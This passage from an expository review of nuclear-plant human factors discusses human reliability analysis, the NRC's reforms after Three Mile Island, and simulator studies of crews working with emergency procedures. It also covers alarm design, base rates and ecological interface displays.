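The reply is convincing for comparisons, which is mainly what Swain and Guttmann intended. They thought their values were good enough to compare designs or procedures within a plant, and to make rough comparisons between plants. In the coolant valve example, the monthly checks cut the risk by a factor of about 2.5 whether people leave the valve in the wrong position 1 time in 100 or 1 time in 10. The reduction depends on how reliable the checks are but not on this error rate, which is the least certain number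 in the calculation. The work can also be useful before anyone calculates a probability. The 1983 edition of Sandia National Laboratories' *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications* lists recognizing error-prone equipment, procedures and working practices as its second purpose.

The reply is much weaker when a plant meets a safety target only because an analyst assumed that the crew will almost always diagnose a rare fault correctly. Bell and Swain recommend varying doubtful estimates to see how much the result changes. If a tenfold change would reverse the decision, the existing evidence can't support that decision, and it is more sensible to change the design or run the scenario with crews.

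### Reactors with no operating record

Designers of small modular reactors expect automatic equipment and natural processes to do more of the work, with fewer people in the control room. Blackett, Olson and Langerak Tottie (2026), in *A Human Reliability Analysis (HRA) Taxonomy for Small Modular Reactors (SMR)*, reviewed the literature and interviewed specialists for the Swedish Radiation Safety Authority. They expect early estimates of human error at these plants to be highly uncertain, because there is little operating experience and little public information about how people will run them. They argue that safer designs can make up for some of that uncertainty, but that analysts still have to examine what people could do wrong.

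The errors that matter may also change. If operators do less during an accident, they have fewer chances to make it worse, but also fewer chances to compensate for a mistake made months earlier. Blackett and colleagues therefore expect hidden errors in design and maintenance to matter more than in studies of older plants. The handbook's coolant valve is still a good model for such errors, although the monthly checks in that example are possible only if a plant has enough staff.

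*Important Human Actions for Advanced Reactors* describes a project by the US NRC and Idaho National Laboratory to use risk estimates in deciding how closely regulators should review the human side of a new design. This is sensible if the estimates are roughly right. But if they leave out an important action, the review may miss it too, so regulators will need some way to look for actions that are not in the risk study.

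## What changed after the accident, and can written procedures replace understanding?

*The Human Factor in Nuclear Power Plant Safety* (Hanauer, 1982) describes how the NRC turned the investigations of Three Mile Island into a plan of action. The agency cross-referenced the recommendations of seven studies and found considerable overlap. All plants were to get better control rooms, better-trained crews and new emergency procedures. The procedures changed the operators' job most, because a crew no longer had to diagnose an accident before responding to it.

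### Changes to the room and the crew

The NRC made every American plant, whether running or under construction, review its control room. A review team listed the tasks operators would perform in an emergency, worked out which readings and controls each task needed, and compared these with what was on the panels. The team also checked the room against written guidelines, recorded the mismatches and decided which to fix. The Lockheed researchers had used similar methods in the 1970s, but utilities had been free to ignore the results.

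The guidelines came out in 1981 as NUREG-0700 (NUREG is the NRC's label for its technical reports). They cover, for example, letter height, the reach to a switch and the grouping of alarms. According to the NRC's *Task I.D*, a record of how the agency handled the control-room recommendations, NUREG-0700 and a few accepted substitutes became the de facto standard, so the NRC dropped a plan to issue a formal one.

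Reviewers can use a checklist of this kind only once the control room has been designed, but by the 1990s companies were seeking approval for new reactors whose computer displays they had not yet designed in detail. NUREG-0711, first published in 1994, gave NRC reviewers a way to judge the design process instead. They check whether the designer has studied earlier plants, decided which tasks to give to people, analysed those tasks, planned the staffing, procedures and training, and finally tested the whole arrangement with operators.

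The NRC also required a safety parameter display, a screen that brings together the few measurements that show whether the plant is safe. These measurements cover the chain reaction, core cooling, the coolant loop, radioactivity and the containment. The Three Mile Island crew had to gather such readings from all over the room. The agency wanted the screens quickly and kept the requirements general so that utilities could choose their own designs. When NRC staff checked the displays at 57 reactors, a large percentage did not meet the requirements, perhaps partly because of this freedom. In 1989 the agency sent utilities examples of designs it had accepted and features it had not.

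Each shift gained a technical advisor with a degree in engineering or science (or the equivalent) and training in how the plant behaves during accidents. The advisor doesn't work the controls and so has time to consider whether the crew's explanation fits the readings. At Three Mile Island, a supervisor arriving for the next shift had by chance brought a fresh view of the problem. From 1985 the NRC let plants combine the job with that of a suitably qualified supervisor, which makes the advisor somewhat less independent of the crew.

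Training also changed. The Kemeny Commission had wanted operators to train for their own plant from the start of their careers onward. In 1987 the NRC adopted a rule that led nearly every plant to acquire a simulator modelled on its own control room. Crews now use these simulators regularly to practise and to keep their licences.

The NRC had little evidence of how much such changes would reduce errors. Its analysts estimated the value of a formal design standard by assuming that it would make operator errors 3 per cent less likely. For a panel showing which safety equipment was out of service, they assumed about 2 per cent. They acknowledged that both percentages were very uncertain. Such a panel might have alerted the Three Mile Island crew to the two closed feedwater valves. The analysts estimated that panels for 71 reactors would cost about $49 million, and the agency closed the matter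 without a new requirement.

A National Research Council panel thought the reforms were too narrow. In the *Introduction* to its 1988 report, the panel distinguished a situational surprise, which people can handle with what they already know, from a fundamental surprise, which shows that their basic beliefs are wrong. It considered the accident a fundamental surprise, but wrote that the industry had come to treat it as situational and had applied "purely technical solutions to human problems". That criticism is a little harsh on the training reforms and the technical advisor, but fair about management, fatigue and morale, which most of the changes did not address.

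### Procedures that begin with symptoms

Before the accident, a plant typically had a separate emergency procedure for each type of accident, such as a loss of coolant or a broken steam pipe. The crew first had to decide which accident they had. If they got this wrong, they could carry out every step correctly and still be following the wrong procedure. If two things had failed at once, as at Three Mile Island, there might be no procedure that fit.

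In the early 1980s, groups of utilities with the same type of reactor wrote new guidelines, which each plant adapted. At a Westinghouse plant, every crew starts with the same procedure after a reactor trip. They check that the automatic equipment has worked, then check a series of readings. The left column of each step gives the expected reading or action, and the right column, headed "response not obtained", gives what to do otherwise. If there is radiation in the containment, for instance, the crew goes to the procedure for a leak there. The crew still ends up using a procedure written for a particular accident, but they choose it by following specific readings.

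Someone also monitors six safety functions: stopping the chain reaction, cooling the core, removing heat through the steam generators, protecting the reactor vessel from damage, keeping the containment sound, and holding enough water in the coolant loop. A short branching chart for each function leads to a colour, from green to red. If one turns red, the crew stops what it is doing and starts a procedure to restore that function, whatever caused the trouble.

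Such rules would have required the crew at Three Mile Island to keep the injection pumps running because the coolant was close to boiling, much as Bert Dunn had proposed in 1978. The approach also resembles Rasmussen's advice to restore the upset balance first and look for the broken part later.

Hanauer connected the training and procedures to Rasmussen's three levels. Memorised immediate actions and simulator practice prepare operators to respond by habit, and written procedures supply the rules. The third level, reasoning from how the plant works, depends on the operators' intelligence, education and training. If the procedures were complete enough, crews might hardly ever need that level.

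### A research programme that stopped and restarted

The NRC had paid for some human factors research since 1972 but had no long-range programme until 1980. *The NRC's Human Factors Research Program* lists budgets of $340,000 for 1977, $345,000 for 1978, $1 million for 1979 and $4 million for 1981. Spending peaked in 1982 at $5.5 million, only 2.2 per cent of the agency's research budget. A plan published in 1983 covered operators' qualifications, procedures, computers, management, human contributions to risk, new technology and severe accidents.

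The NRC ended the programme in 1985, and by 1987 only the work on human reliability remained. The National Research Council panel could not establish why the NRC had ended it, but heard four explanations: general cuts in federal spending, managers' doubts about the value of the research, disappointment with its usefulness for regulatory decisions, and a belief among some executives that five years had been enough to solve the main problems.

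The last explanation is hard to reconcile with the many safety parameter displays that had not met the requirements. The NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards objected at the time. It accepted that industry could do much of the research, but wanted the NRC to lead and to spend $2 million to $3 million a year. The NRC began a new plan in June 1987. The panel welcomed the plan but noted that the NRC had often cut or postponed longer projects partway through.

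### Testing crews where the procedures ran out

The studies the NRC paid for after the restart included one on whether crews following written procedures still had to understand an emergency. *An Empirical Investigation of Operator Performance in Cognitively Demanding Simulated Emergencies* (Roth, Mumaw and Lewis, 1994) reports on crews at two plants with pressurised-water reactors. Roth and Mumaw worked for Westinghouse, whose customers used the guidelines behind these procedures, and Lewis worked for the NRC. The study grew out of the project to simulate an operator's reasoning on a computer. Small trials for that project had suggested that people thought a good deal even with the procedures in front of them, but those trials had involved only pairs of instructors.

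The new study used 11 crews at each plant, who were in the simulator for their regular training. About half worked on shift, and the rest were office staff who kept up their licences. A full crew had five people: a supervising operator who read out the procedure, two operators at the panels, a shift supervisor and a technical advisor. Some crews had four, with one person serving as both shift supervisor and technical advisor. The instructors told the crews to use anything they would use in a real emergency.

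Roth and colleagues designed two emergencies, and each plant ran its own version of both. They discarded four runs, two because too many of the crew knew what was coming and two because emergency injection had started by accident. That left 38:

| Emergency | Crews | Gap in the procedures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leak into a low-pressure system, plant 1 | 11 | No instructions for finding the leak | 8 explained all the symptoms by one leak |
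| The same, plant 2 | 9 | Most crews could not reach the right procedure, and it did not cover a second leak | All 9 found trouble in the low-pressure system, and 5 traced the second leak, one of them with an instructor's help |
| Loss of feedwater, plant 1 | 8 | No help with a leaking relief valve | 5 recognised the leak |
| The same, plant 2 | 10 | The same, and some later steps would have undone the repair | 7 had the leak, and 5 of them recognised it |

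The researchers videotaped the crews and picked out every action or remark that no procedure step had called for. They treated these as evidence of situation assessment (explaining the plant's behaviour) and response planning (deciding what to do about it). The method misses anything that people thought but did not say. It also depends heavily on Roth, who prepared the transcripts.

### Finding a leak unaided

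In the first emergency, reactor water entered the residual heat removal system, which cools the reactor at low pressure some time after a shutdown. Part of this system lies outside the containment, but its relief valve discharges into a drain tank inside, and that tank soon burst. The first radiation alarms therefore came from the containment and pointed to an ordinary leak there. The procedures directed the crews to the instructions for that kind of leak.

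At plant 1, a pipe then burst in the neighbouring auxiliary building. Crews eventually reached a step that required them to try to identify and isolate the leak but didn't explain how. Five of the 11 crews had noticed an early alarm for high pressure in the low-pressure system, and four of them soon knew where the trouble was. Of the six crews that missed the alarm, four recognised the problem only after an instructor, playing a worker in the auxiliary building, telephoned with a report or a strong hint.

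The other two never got that call. One of them, crew J, began with the burst drain tank and listed everything that could flow into it. They first suspected the seals of the main coolant pumps and shut off that path, but the pressure kept falling. The supervising operator then asked which alarm had printed first, and the technical advisor found the missed alarm. Two operators worked out that reactor water could be flowing backwards through leaking check valves. Before closing a valve to stop the flow, the crew made sure they did not need the pump that this would cut off.

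Crew L had much the same evidence but never found the source, and ended up believing there were two separate leaks. Crews J and L got the same amount of help from their procedures, so the difference lay in how they reasoned and used what they had.

Wrong first guesses were common, as they had been at Three Mile Island. Five crews at plant 1 started with a fairly implausible explanation. Three of them later found a better one, each time suggested by someone who had not proposed the first. Three cases are few, but they support the idea behind the technical advisor, that a second person may drop an explanation more easily than the person who proposed it.

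At plant 2, the leak broke through a heat exchanger into a separate cooling-water system. This plant did have a procedure for leaks outside the containment, and a step in the ordinary leak procedure could send crews to it if there was radiation in the auxiliary building. But the researchers timed the event so that the radiation appeared late. Six of the nine crews passed the step before the radiation appeared, and two followed a route that never reached it. Only one crew reached the step when its condition was met.

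Five crews realised that something was odd because signs they expected were missing. The pressure was falling so fast that a leak inside the containment should have raised the humidity and pressure of the air there, but neither had risen. They had no alarm for this, so they needed an idea of what an ordinary leak looks like to notice it.

### Leaving a procedure that led nowhere

One crew at plant 2 got caught in a loop between two procedures. Because the pressure was rising slightly, the leak procedure sent them to the one for shutting down emergency injection. They turned off a pump, the pressure fell, and the instructions sent them back to the start of the leak procedure. They turned the pump on again, the pressure rose slightly, and they were soon shutting down injection for the second time. They could have repeated this indefinitely without reaching the procedure they needed, which was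 for cooling the plant and lowering its pressure.

The technical advisor saw what was happening and suggested leaving the pump off, so that the pressure would be falling when they reached the branching step and they could continue through the procedure. An expert on the guidelines later told the researchers that it would have been better to turn the pump on as instructed and refuse the second transfer. Both options required the crew to know what the steps were for and to depart from the procedure's wording.

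Another crew found a layout error in a written procedure. In one step, operators had to check for high radiation in the steam lines, a sign of a burst steam generator tube. Because of the error, they had to go to the procedure for a burst tube if they found none. The supervising operator noticed this, and the shift supervisor agreed not to switch to that procedure.

Some steps need interpretation even when they contain no mistakes. One step, meant to detect a broken steam pipe, required the crew to say whether the pressure in the steam generators was "stable or increasing". But the pressure also falls when operators deliberately cool the plant, and training taught them to count that as stable. Twelve crews reached the step with falling pressure. Nine treated it as stable and went on, although a strictly literal answer would have sent them back to the beginning.

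Crews had to look for the leak without neglecting the main procedure. Some split into two groups, so that one followed the procedure while the other looked for the leak. These crews reached the cooldown procedure in 33 minutes on average, compared with 52 for crews that switched between the two jobs. But crews chose how to work, so better crews may have been more inclined to split up. The two groups also needed to keep talking to each other. In one crew, the group looking for the leak had shut off equipment that the other group needed a few steps later.

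### Waiting for permission

The second emergency looked a lot like Three Mile Island. The plant lost all its feedwater, and the crew, following the recovery procedure, briefly opened the pressurizer's relief valve. The valve then leaked, although the panel showed it closed. Pressure fell while the water level in the pressurizer eventually rose, as in 1979.

This time the falling pressure had another possible cause, because the crews were cooling the plant rapidly to get feedwater back, and cooling lowers both pressure and level. At plant 1, crew M saw that cooling could not explain a rising level, suspected the relief valve and closed the block valve behind it before the drain tank burst. Crew E noticed the same symptoms but treated them separately. They saw the tank burst and wondered about a pump seal, but never connected the two.

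The crews at plant 1 also had to decide whether to start emergency injection. An early step had blocked its automatic start, and the procedure included a caution that operators might need to start it by hand "if conditions degrade". Injection would replace the lost water but could delay the recovery of feedwater.

Conditions did degrade. Steam collected at the top of the reactor vessel, and in at least four runs the water level there fell below 90 per cent. Six of the eight crews discussed starting injection. Only one favoured it, and its technical advisor recommended waiting. Four of the six decided against it because they could find no instruction to inject. Afterwards, six of the eight crews said they thought they had to wait for an explicit criterion, such as a vessel level below 40 per cent. Even when the instructor pointed out the caution, they did not think it applied.

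Half of these crews had not read the caution aloud, so poor wording or haste may explain part of this. At plant 2, where nine of the ten crews read it, some considered conditions degraded once the pressurizer level dropped below 17 per cent. Waiting may also have been reasonable. One supervising operator checked that the core was still being cooled and told the crew, "We have a problem but it is not yet critical." The instructors ended the exercises before the level reached 40 per cent, so nobody knows whether the crews would have waited that long.

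The same crews were willing to improvise in other situations. Four of the five that recognised the leak closed the block valve without an instruction, because doing so was easy to undo and could do little harm. In the other emergency, they were also more comfortable closing a valve when they could reopen it. They seem to have wanted written authority mainly for decisions with serious drawbacks either way, which the procedure's writers had left to them.

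### When the crews overruled the text

At plant 2 the crews did recover feedwater, by an unusual route, and then had to return to their earlier procedure. One of its steps would have closed the valves they had just opened. All eight crews that got this far left the valves open. The guidelines' background document already described this sort of problem and stated that operators would need to use judgement.

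Another, much harder step required emergency injection if the pressure was below 1,830 psi, as it was for all seven crews that reached it. Unneeded injection could make them lose the feedwater again. All seven decided that the low pressure came from their own cooling and skipped the step. Five were right, but the other two still had an open leak and needed the injection.

So the crews' judgement was right five times out of seven, while following the instruction literally would have been right twice. But missing a leak may be worse than having to recover feedwater a second time. One of the two mistaken crews later started injection because of a different written criterion, based on how close the water was to boiling, so following the procedure corrected their error. In the other crew, the supervising operator had not found the leak by the end of the exercise, but was working practically alone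 because the other three members knew the scenario and were only supplying readings.

### How many crews failed?

Roth and colleagues identify one crew in each of the four scenarios that did not explain the situation correctly and so did not take the right action. That is 4 in 38, or roughly 10 per cent. They suggest that analysts could consider this figure when estimating how often crews will misdiagnose a rare and complicated event.

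The failure rate is better read as a minimum. In the feedwater emergency at plant 1, three of the eight crews never recognised the leak, but the researchers count only one of them as having failed. With only 38 runs, the true rate for emergencies like these could also be anywhere from about 3 to 25 per cent, even if the runs were independent. They weren't fully independent, because most crews appear twice.

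Roth and colleagues point out that the procedures would eventually have led even the crews with a wrong explanation to actions that prevented serious core damage. The chance of failing to protect the core would therefore be well below 10 per cent, though it is not possible to tell from the study how far below.

### What are procedures for?

The report sets out three ways to interpret these results. One is that procedures should cover every contingency, so each gap is a defect to repair. There is a good case for this view, since a written instruction is available to every crew, including those like crew L, and improvements to it last after experienced operators retire. Some gaps have been repaired. The plant corrected the misprint, and a newer edition of the Westinghouse guidelines added the missing route to the procedure for leaks outside the containment.

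But plant 2 already had that route, and most of its crews missed it because the radiation appeared a few minutes too late. Procedure writers could fix this case by telling crews to watch for radiation continuously, but they would then need to do the same for every other symptom that might arrive late, and the list of things to watch would keep growing. No one can test every order in which the symptoms of several faults might appear.

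Another interpretation is that procedures are a safety net. They only have to keep the core from serious damage, even if they don't find the fault or deal with it elegantly, and they would have prevented such damage in all four scenarios. On this view, the crews' own diagnosis was unnecessary and perhaps unwise, since the operators at Three Mile Island had also acted on their own explanation and ruined the reactor. The crew that overruled the pressure step and was later saved by a written criterion is an example of procedures serving this purpose.

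Relying on it takes longer. In the first emergency, the plant would have lost a large amount of reactor water before the procedures dealt with the leak. In the second, the vessel level would have dropped below 40 per cent. If anything else had failed in the meantime, the crew would have had a much smaller margin for recovery.

Roth and colleagues favour a third interpretation, which is that unexpected situations will keep arising, so crews need to understand the plant and the reasoning behind its procedures. The best argument for this is in the procedures themselves. Their writers told crews to find a leak, left injection to their discretion, and expected them to recognise steps that would undo a repair. Operators need some understanding to follow those instructions. The researchers recommend training in diagnosis and in the logic that connects the procedures, as well as displays that help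 crews separate the effects of a fault from the effects of their own actions.

They also concede that their data do not settle the matter. The study had no comparison group that followed every step literally, so it can't show that thinking crews would have had safer plants. Some steps had no usable literal meaning, so crews had to do more than read and obey. But two of the seven crews were wrong about the pressure step, so the study doesn't support giving crews full discretion either.

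The evidence best supports combining the safety net of written procedures with the crew's understanding. The procedures protect the core when the crew is wrong, and the crew's understanding limits the harm when the procedures are slow or don't fit the situation. Most of the crews already worked roughly this way. Before departing from the procedures, they usually looked for contrary evidence, considered what would happen if they were wrong, and got the shift supervisor's agreement.

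How much understanding matters depends on how often such situations arise, which the study was not designed to measure. The researchers chose overlapping faults and timed them so that the procedures would fit badly. In a more ordinary emergency, following the steps might be enough for nearly every crew. Roth and colleagues argue that their situations belong to general types that will occur elsewhere, and they cite reviews of real incidents with several faults at once. Those reviews show that such events happen, but they are a poor guide to how often, because investigators tend to write up the complicated incidents.

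## How do operators notice that something is wrong, and can better displays help?

A crew can start an emergency procedure only once it knows that something is wrong. In the 1994 simulator study, six of the 11 crews at one plant missed an early alarm that pointed to the leak, even though they were expecting trouble. Researchers who watched operators at work in the 1990s concluded that it was mostly wrong to describe an ordinary shift as a vigilance task, in which a person watches steady readings for hours and tries not to miss a change.

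### Monitoring a healthy plant

Mumaw, Roth and colleagues (2000), in *There is more to monitoring a nuclear power plant*, observed and interviewed operators at two plants during normal running. Roth, in *Finishing the Interface Design*, adds that both plants were in Canada. One had almost only hard-wired instruments, and the other had slightly more computer displays.

They found that the hard part of monitoring was deciding which of many changes mattered. Operators rarely had to spot a faint sign of trouble against a quiet background. For example, a tile may light up for low flow through a pump. The alarm means nothing if a maintenance crew has shut the pump down, but it may be the first sign of a serious fault if the pump should be running. The tile looks the same in both cases, so the operator has to know what work is going on in the plant and how each job affects the readings. Roth therefore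 describes monitoring as problem solving.

The operators also changed the control room to suit the situation. They made important readings stand out, got rid of meaningless changes, and created information the designers had not provided. Roth calls this "finishing the design". For example, an operator filling a tank might set an adjustable alarm just below the desired level, so that it serves as a reminder to stop rather than a warning.

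The tape and paint that operators put on their panels before 1979 corrected permanent faults in the layout. Operators in the Canadian control rooms made adjustments based on which reading would matter that night, which a designer could not have known. This is a good reason to let operators adjust displays and alarms. But an adjustment can stay in place after it is no longer needed, and a colleague on the next shift may not know that someone has changed an alarm setting.

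The team then observed 11 operators for about 88 hours in a newer, computer-based control room (Vicente, Roth and Mumaw, 2001, *How do operators monitor a complex, dynamic work domain?*). These operators used many of the same strategies as those at the older plants but usually carried them out in different ways. According to a conference paper from the same project, *More About Operator Monitoring under Normal Operations*, they also paced their work to avoid overloading themselves and needed to know more about the interface. Besides knowing where to look, as at a wall of dials, an operator at a computer has to know which screen holds the reading and how to call it up.

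Operators used similar strategies at three plants, which suggests that the findings aren't peculiar to one control room. However, the observers recorded what operators did, not how many faults they caught or missed. The studies therefore explain what makes monitoring difficult but don't show that the operators' own solutions made the plants safer.

### The operator who could not explain it

Operators may notice things without being able to say how. David Woods has described simulator sessions held in the year after Three Mile Island, in which observers saw one operator walk over to the reactor controls during several faults. They could not tell what had prompted him, and when they asked, they got only vague answers.

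The usual explanation is the sound of the panel's mechanical counters, which showed the positions of the control rods and clicked as the rods moved. Someone who had worked near the counters for years could hear unexpected clicking and turn towards it without thinking about the noise. This fits Rasmussen's idea of a fast, subconscious processor.

The explanation is plausible but rests on an anecdote. Researchers could test it by silencing the counters and seeing whether the operator still walked over at the right time. If the explanation is correct, a plant that replaced its counters with silent digital ones would lose a useful signal that nobody had listed as a requirement.

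*Voice Loops as Coordination Aids in Space Shuttle Mission Control*, by Patterson, Watts-Perotti and Woods, describes a similar skill and draws on more than 130 hours of observation. Flight controllers typically listened to at least four audio channels at once while doing other work. In one simulation, the controller for the shuttle's mechanical systems saw her data change abruptly. She checked several channels and eventually heard a colleague tell the flight director that part of the electrical supply had failed, which explained the change. Woods uses the term "preattentive reference" for designs that let people keep track of events without giving those events their full attention.

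### Why most alarms can be false

A conventional alarm needs the operator's full attention, and it may not deserve it. Suppose an automatic system checks a piece of equipment over and over, and there is a real fault in 1 check out of every 1,000. The alarm catches 99 per cent of faults and sounds falsely on only 1 per cent of healthy checks. In 100,000 checks, the results would be:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
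|---|---|---|---|
| Real fault | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| No fault | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,098 | 98,902 | 100,000 |

Only 99 of the 1,098 alarms, or about 9 per cent, are real. The alarm is quite accurate, but healthy checks are so common that even a small share of them produces far more alarms than the faults do. The share of checks with a real fault is called the base rate, and people often forget to account for it.

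Engineers can reduce false alarms by requiring a bigger deviation before the alarm sounds. Suppose this cuts the false-alarm rate from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent but also lowers the share of faults caught from 99 to 90 per cent. Nearly half of the alarms are now real, but the system misses ten faults in every hundred instead of one. In signal detection theory, the mathematical study of such decisions, moving the threshold changes the *criterion*. To get fewer false alarms without missing more faults, engineers have to improve *sensitivity*, for example with a better sensor.

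The operator then applies a personal criterion to decide whether to believe the alarm. The NRC's *The Effects of Alarm Display, Processing, and Availability on Crew Performance* (2000) explains as background that operators look for other evidence when an alarm points to an unlikely event. This is sensible because if a second, independent check is as accurate as the first and also signals a fault, the chance that the fault is real rises from 9 to about 91 per cent. The second check adds nothing if both use the same faulty sensor.

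Sarter (2005) points out that an alarm with too little information forces people to stop what they are doing to find out whether they needed to stop. An alarm that indicated its source and urgency would let them decide sooner. In *A study on trust in alarms in a nuclear power plant*, undergraduates running a simplified simulation performed better with three-state alarms than with two-state ones, and trusted the three-state alarms more. This result is encouraging, but the students had none of an operator's experience with false alarms.

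Alarm overload during an accident is a different problem, because most of the alarms may be correct. When a feedwater pump stops, the plant can also correctly signal low flow, low pressure and a falling water level. *Sorting the Wheat from the Chaff* (Stanton et al.) cites an estimate of 50 to 300 alarms a minute in a major nuclear incident. Even at the lower rate, an operator would have little more than a second for each. Better sensors would not help, because the extra alarms are redundant rather than false.

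At Three Mile Island, one button silenced every alarm and also stopped all the lights flashing, so operators could stop the noise only by losing the flashing that marked new alarms. Important alarms sounded no different from the rest, according to the NRC's account of the Rogovin inquiry.

### Testing alarm designs with crews

A computer can filter out many of these messages before they reach the operator. In a 1980s experiment described by the NRC, filtering removed about half of the alarms. Seven two-person crews each worked through 12 simulated scenarios with three systems: unfiltered text, filtered text, and filtered text combined with diagrams. The crews' diagnoses and actions did not differ significantly between the systems, although crews detected faults faster with text. The NRC's researchers considered the results hard to interpret because the systems differed in both filtering and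 display.

Their own experiment, published in 2000, separated the two. Six crews of professional operators, each with a reactor operator and a turbine operator, used a full simulator at Halden. The researchers varied three features of the alarm system:

- **Display:** alarms appeared on tiles in fixed positions, on tiles combined with a list of messages, or within the diagrams of the plant.
- **Processing:** the computer showed every alarm, removed nuisance alarms, or removed both nuisance and redundant ones.
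- **Availability:** the computer either hid the less important alarms until an operator asked for them or put them on a separate screen.

The researchers combined these features into eight alarm systems. Each crew completed 16 trials, using every system once in a simple scenario and once in a complex one. The researchers measured how the plant behaved, how well the crews did their tasks, how much they understood and how hard they had to work.

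The alarm systems made little difference. All the crews detected the disturbances and dealt with them effectively, even when the computer showed every alarm. The few effects mostly depended on how complex the scenario was. The researchers considered whether a flaw in the experiment had hidden larger effects, and decided that it had not. They thought the crews did well because all the systems were reasonably well designed and because the operators had plenty of other information to use when an alarm display was awkward.

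This explanation is believable, particularly after the Canadian field studies, but the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit. As a rough guide, if two systems were equally good, at least five of six crews would by chance do better with the new one about 1 time in 9. A system that helped five crews out of six would therefore be hard to distinguish from chance. The researchers also left out deliberately bad designs, so the results do not show that crews can cope with any alarm system.

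However, the operators clearly preferred the largest reduction in alarms, which removed about three-quarters of the total by filtering out both nuisance and redundant alarms. They did not identify any important information that it had removed. Filtering out nuisance alarms alone removed about half. Operators preferred to have the less important alarms hidden, provided they could still look them up. A separate list was distracting and might be mistaken for the main one.

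Operators also wanted different alarm displays at different times. Tiles were best early in a disturbance, when operators needed to see quickly which parts of the plant were in trouble. A list was more useful later, because the order of the alarms helped explain how the problem had started, but operators disliked scrolling through it and often stopped using it when they were busy. Alarms within the plant diagrams made it easier to connect a warning to a piece of equipment, but only when the relevant diagram was on the screen. The researchers suggested combining all three.

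The NRC treated the crews' good performance and their comments as support for its alarm guidelines. The comments are useful evidence, especially about problems such as scrolling, but the performance is much weaker support. Crews did about equally well with every system, so their results give little reason to choose one guideline over another.

### Showing the balance as well as the pipes

Even improved alarms can warn only of conditions that someone thought to set a limit for. Ecological interface design instead shows the physical and functional limits of a system directly, so that operators can see when the plant breaks one of them, whatever the cause. Rasmussen and Vicente (1988) proposed the method in *On Applying the Skills, Rules, Knowledge Framework to Interface Design*. In this method, a display should support all three of Rasmussen's levels of control without forcing people to work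 at a higher level than the task requires. For example, an operator who can see that two quantities no longer match does not have to work it out from a set of numbers.

Designers use the abstraction hierarchy to decide what to show, including mass and energy balances as well as pumps and valves. They use the three levels to decide how to show it.

The condenser, where steam from the turbine turns back into water, is a good example. A conventional display, called a mimic, is a diagram of the pipes, pumps and valves with readings next to them. It shows the operator where everything is, but the operator has to calculate how much heat the condenser is removing. If 50 cubic metres of seawater pass through each second and get 10°C warmer, they carry away about 2,000 megawatts. The operator then has to compare this with the heat the steam is giving up.

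*Providing Operator Support during Monitoring for Unanticipated Events through Ecological Interface Design* (Lau, Jamieson and colleagues, 2008) shows an ecological display for this part of a plant. The display has areas for the mass and energy going in and out, and it sets the heat lost next to the heat gained by the seawater. Operators can see a mismatch before any single reading reaches its alarm limit. They then know that something is wrong, though they may not know whether the cause is a leak, a blocked tube or a bad sensor.

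The display needs enough sensors to calculate each balance, and a faulty sensor can make it show a mismatch that doesn't exist in the plant. This false mismatch may still be useful because it can alert operators to the faulty sensor, which can go unnoticed on a mimic if its reading looks normal. The display also takes up space and requires training, so showing the physics well isn't enough to justify it.

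### Six crews and three kinds of display

Lau and colleagues tested such displays at Halden with six licensed crews from a boiling-water reactor, using a simulator of the same type of plant. Each crew again had a reactor operator and a turbine operator. The researchers had designed ecological displays only for the turbine side, so they compared only the turbine operators.

Each operator used three sets of displays. The traditional set was a computer version of the plant's original wall panels. The advanced set kept the same diagrams but added small graphs of recent trends and some other graphics. The ecological set showed the balances, and operators could still use the traditional displays for the rest of the plant. The alarms were the same in all three.

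The crews trained for seven hours and then worked through six scenarios over two days. The plant's procedures covered three of the scenarios but could not resolve the unfamiliar faults in the other three. In each scenario, the first alarm came after five to ten minutes, though an attentive operator might notice a problem before then. The crew then spent about half an hour dealing with it. An expert on the plant watched and awarded points for actions on a list drawn up beforehand.

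The researchers expected the ecological displays to help most with the unfamiliar faults, both before and after the alarm. In fact they helped only before it:

| | Before the first alarm | After the first alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Faults covered by procedures | Little difference | Little difference |
| Unfamiliar faults | Ecological displays clearly better | Little difference |

Average scores across all conditions did not differ significantly between the three kinds of display. But the pattern in the table was statistically significant and accounted for about 12 per cent of the variation in scores.

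Lau and colleagues suggest two reasons why the advantage disappeared after the alarm. By then much of the work was carrying out known actions, for which conventional displays are good enough. The team had also kept the same controls in all three sets, so operators had to carry out those actions in the same way. Both reasons are plausible, but the researchers proposed them after seeing the results, so another experiment would have to test them.

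Catherine Burns and colleagues reported separately on the same operators' situation awareness in *Evidence that ecological interface design supports situation awareness*, and their results also favoured the ecological displays. It makes sense that an operator who understands the plant better would notice an unfamiliar fault sooner. But both results come from the same six crews, so the second does not independently confirm the first.

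The advantage before the alarm was measured in only six runs with each kind of display. The expert who scored the operators watched them live and presumably knew which displays they were using. The analysis also adjusted the scores for how difficult the operators had found the work. Both newer sets of displays seemed to make the work easier, so the adjustment could have removed part of their benefit or otherwise distorted the comparison.

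Inexperience probably lowered the operators' performance with the new displays. They had only seven hours of training, compared with years of using the diagrams on which the traditional set was based, which makes the new displays' advantage impressive. But people may also look more carefully at a display that is new to them, and this effect would wear off. A trial in which crews used the displays for several months could separate the two effects.

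Other studies give ecological displays some support. Lau and colleagues cite many laboratory studies in which these displays improved performance. They also cite an experiment by Greg Jamieson with professional operators in a full petrochemical simulator, which agreed with much of the laboratory work. Two earlier studies of power plants used students, and neither tested a full ecological display against a conventional one. As of 2008, the nuclear industry had not widely adopted ecological displays. The Halden result is a good reason to try them for monitoring, but not to remove the plant diagrams that operators use for other work.

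### Panels and screens

Many plants have to replace ageing dials and switches with computers. On a conventional panel, every instrument has a fixed place and is always visible. A computer can combine readings in more useful ways, but it can show only some of them at once. O'Hara, Brown and colleagues, in *The Effects of Interface Management Tasks on Crew Performance and Safety*, call finding and arranging the information a secondary task, which operators have to do on top of running the plant. The extra work is a particular problem in an emergency, when operators need many readings and have little time to look for them.

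Computers also change how much operators can see of each other's work. Colleagues can see that an operator standing at the feedwater panel is working on the feedwater, but it is harder to tell what someone sitting at a screen is doing. Savchenko, Medema and colleagues argue in *Comparison of Mutual Awareness in Analog vs. Digital Control Rooms* that crews need to communicate differently when they move to digital equipment. At Olkiluoto 3, a Finnish reactor with a computerised control room, each operator has eight screens, and three large wall displays restore a shared view of the plant's state. A supervisor still can't tell from the wall displays which screen an operator is reading.

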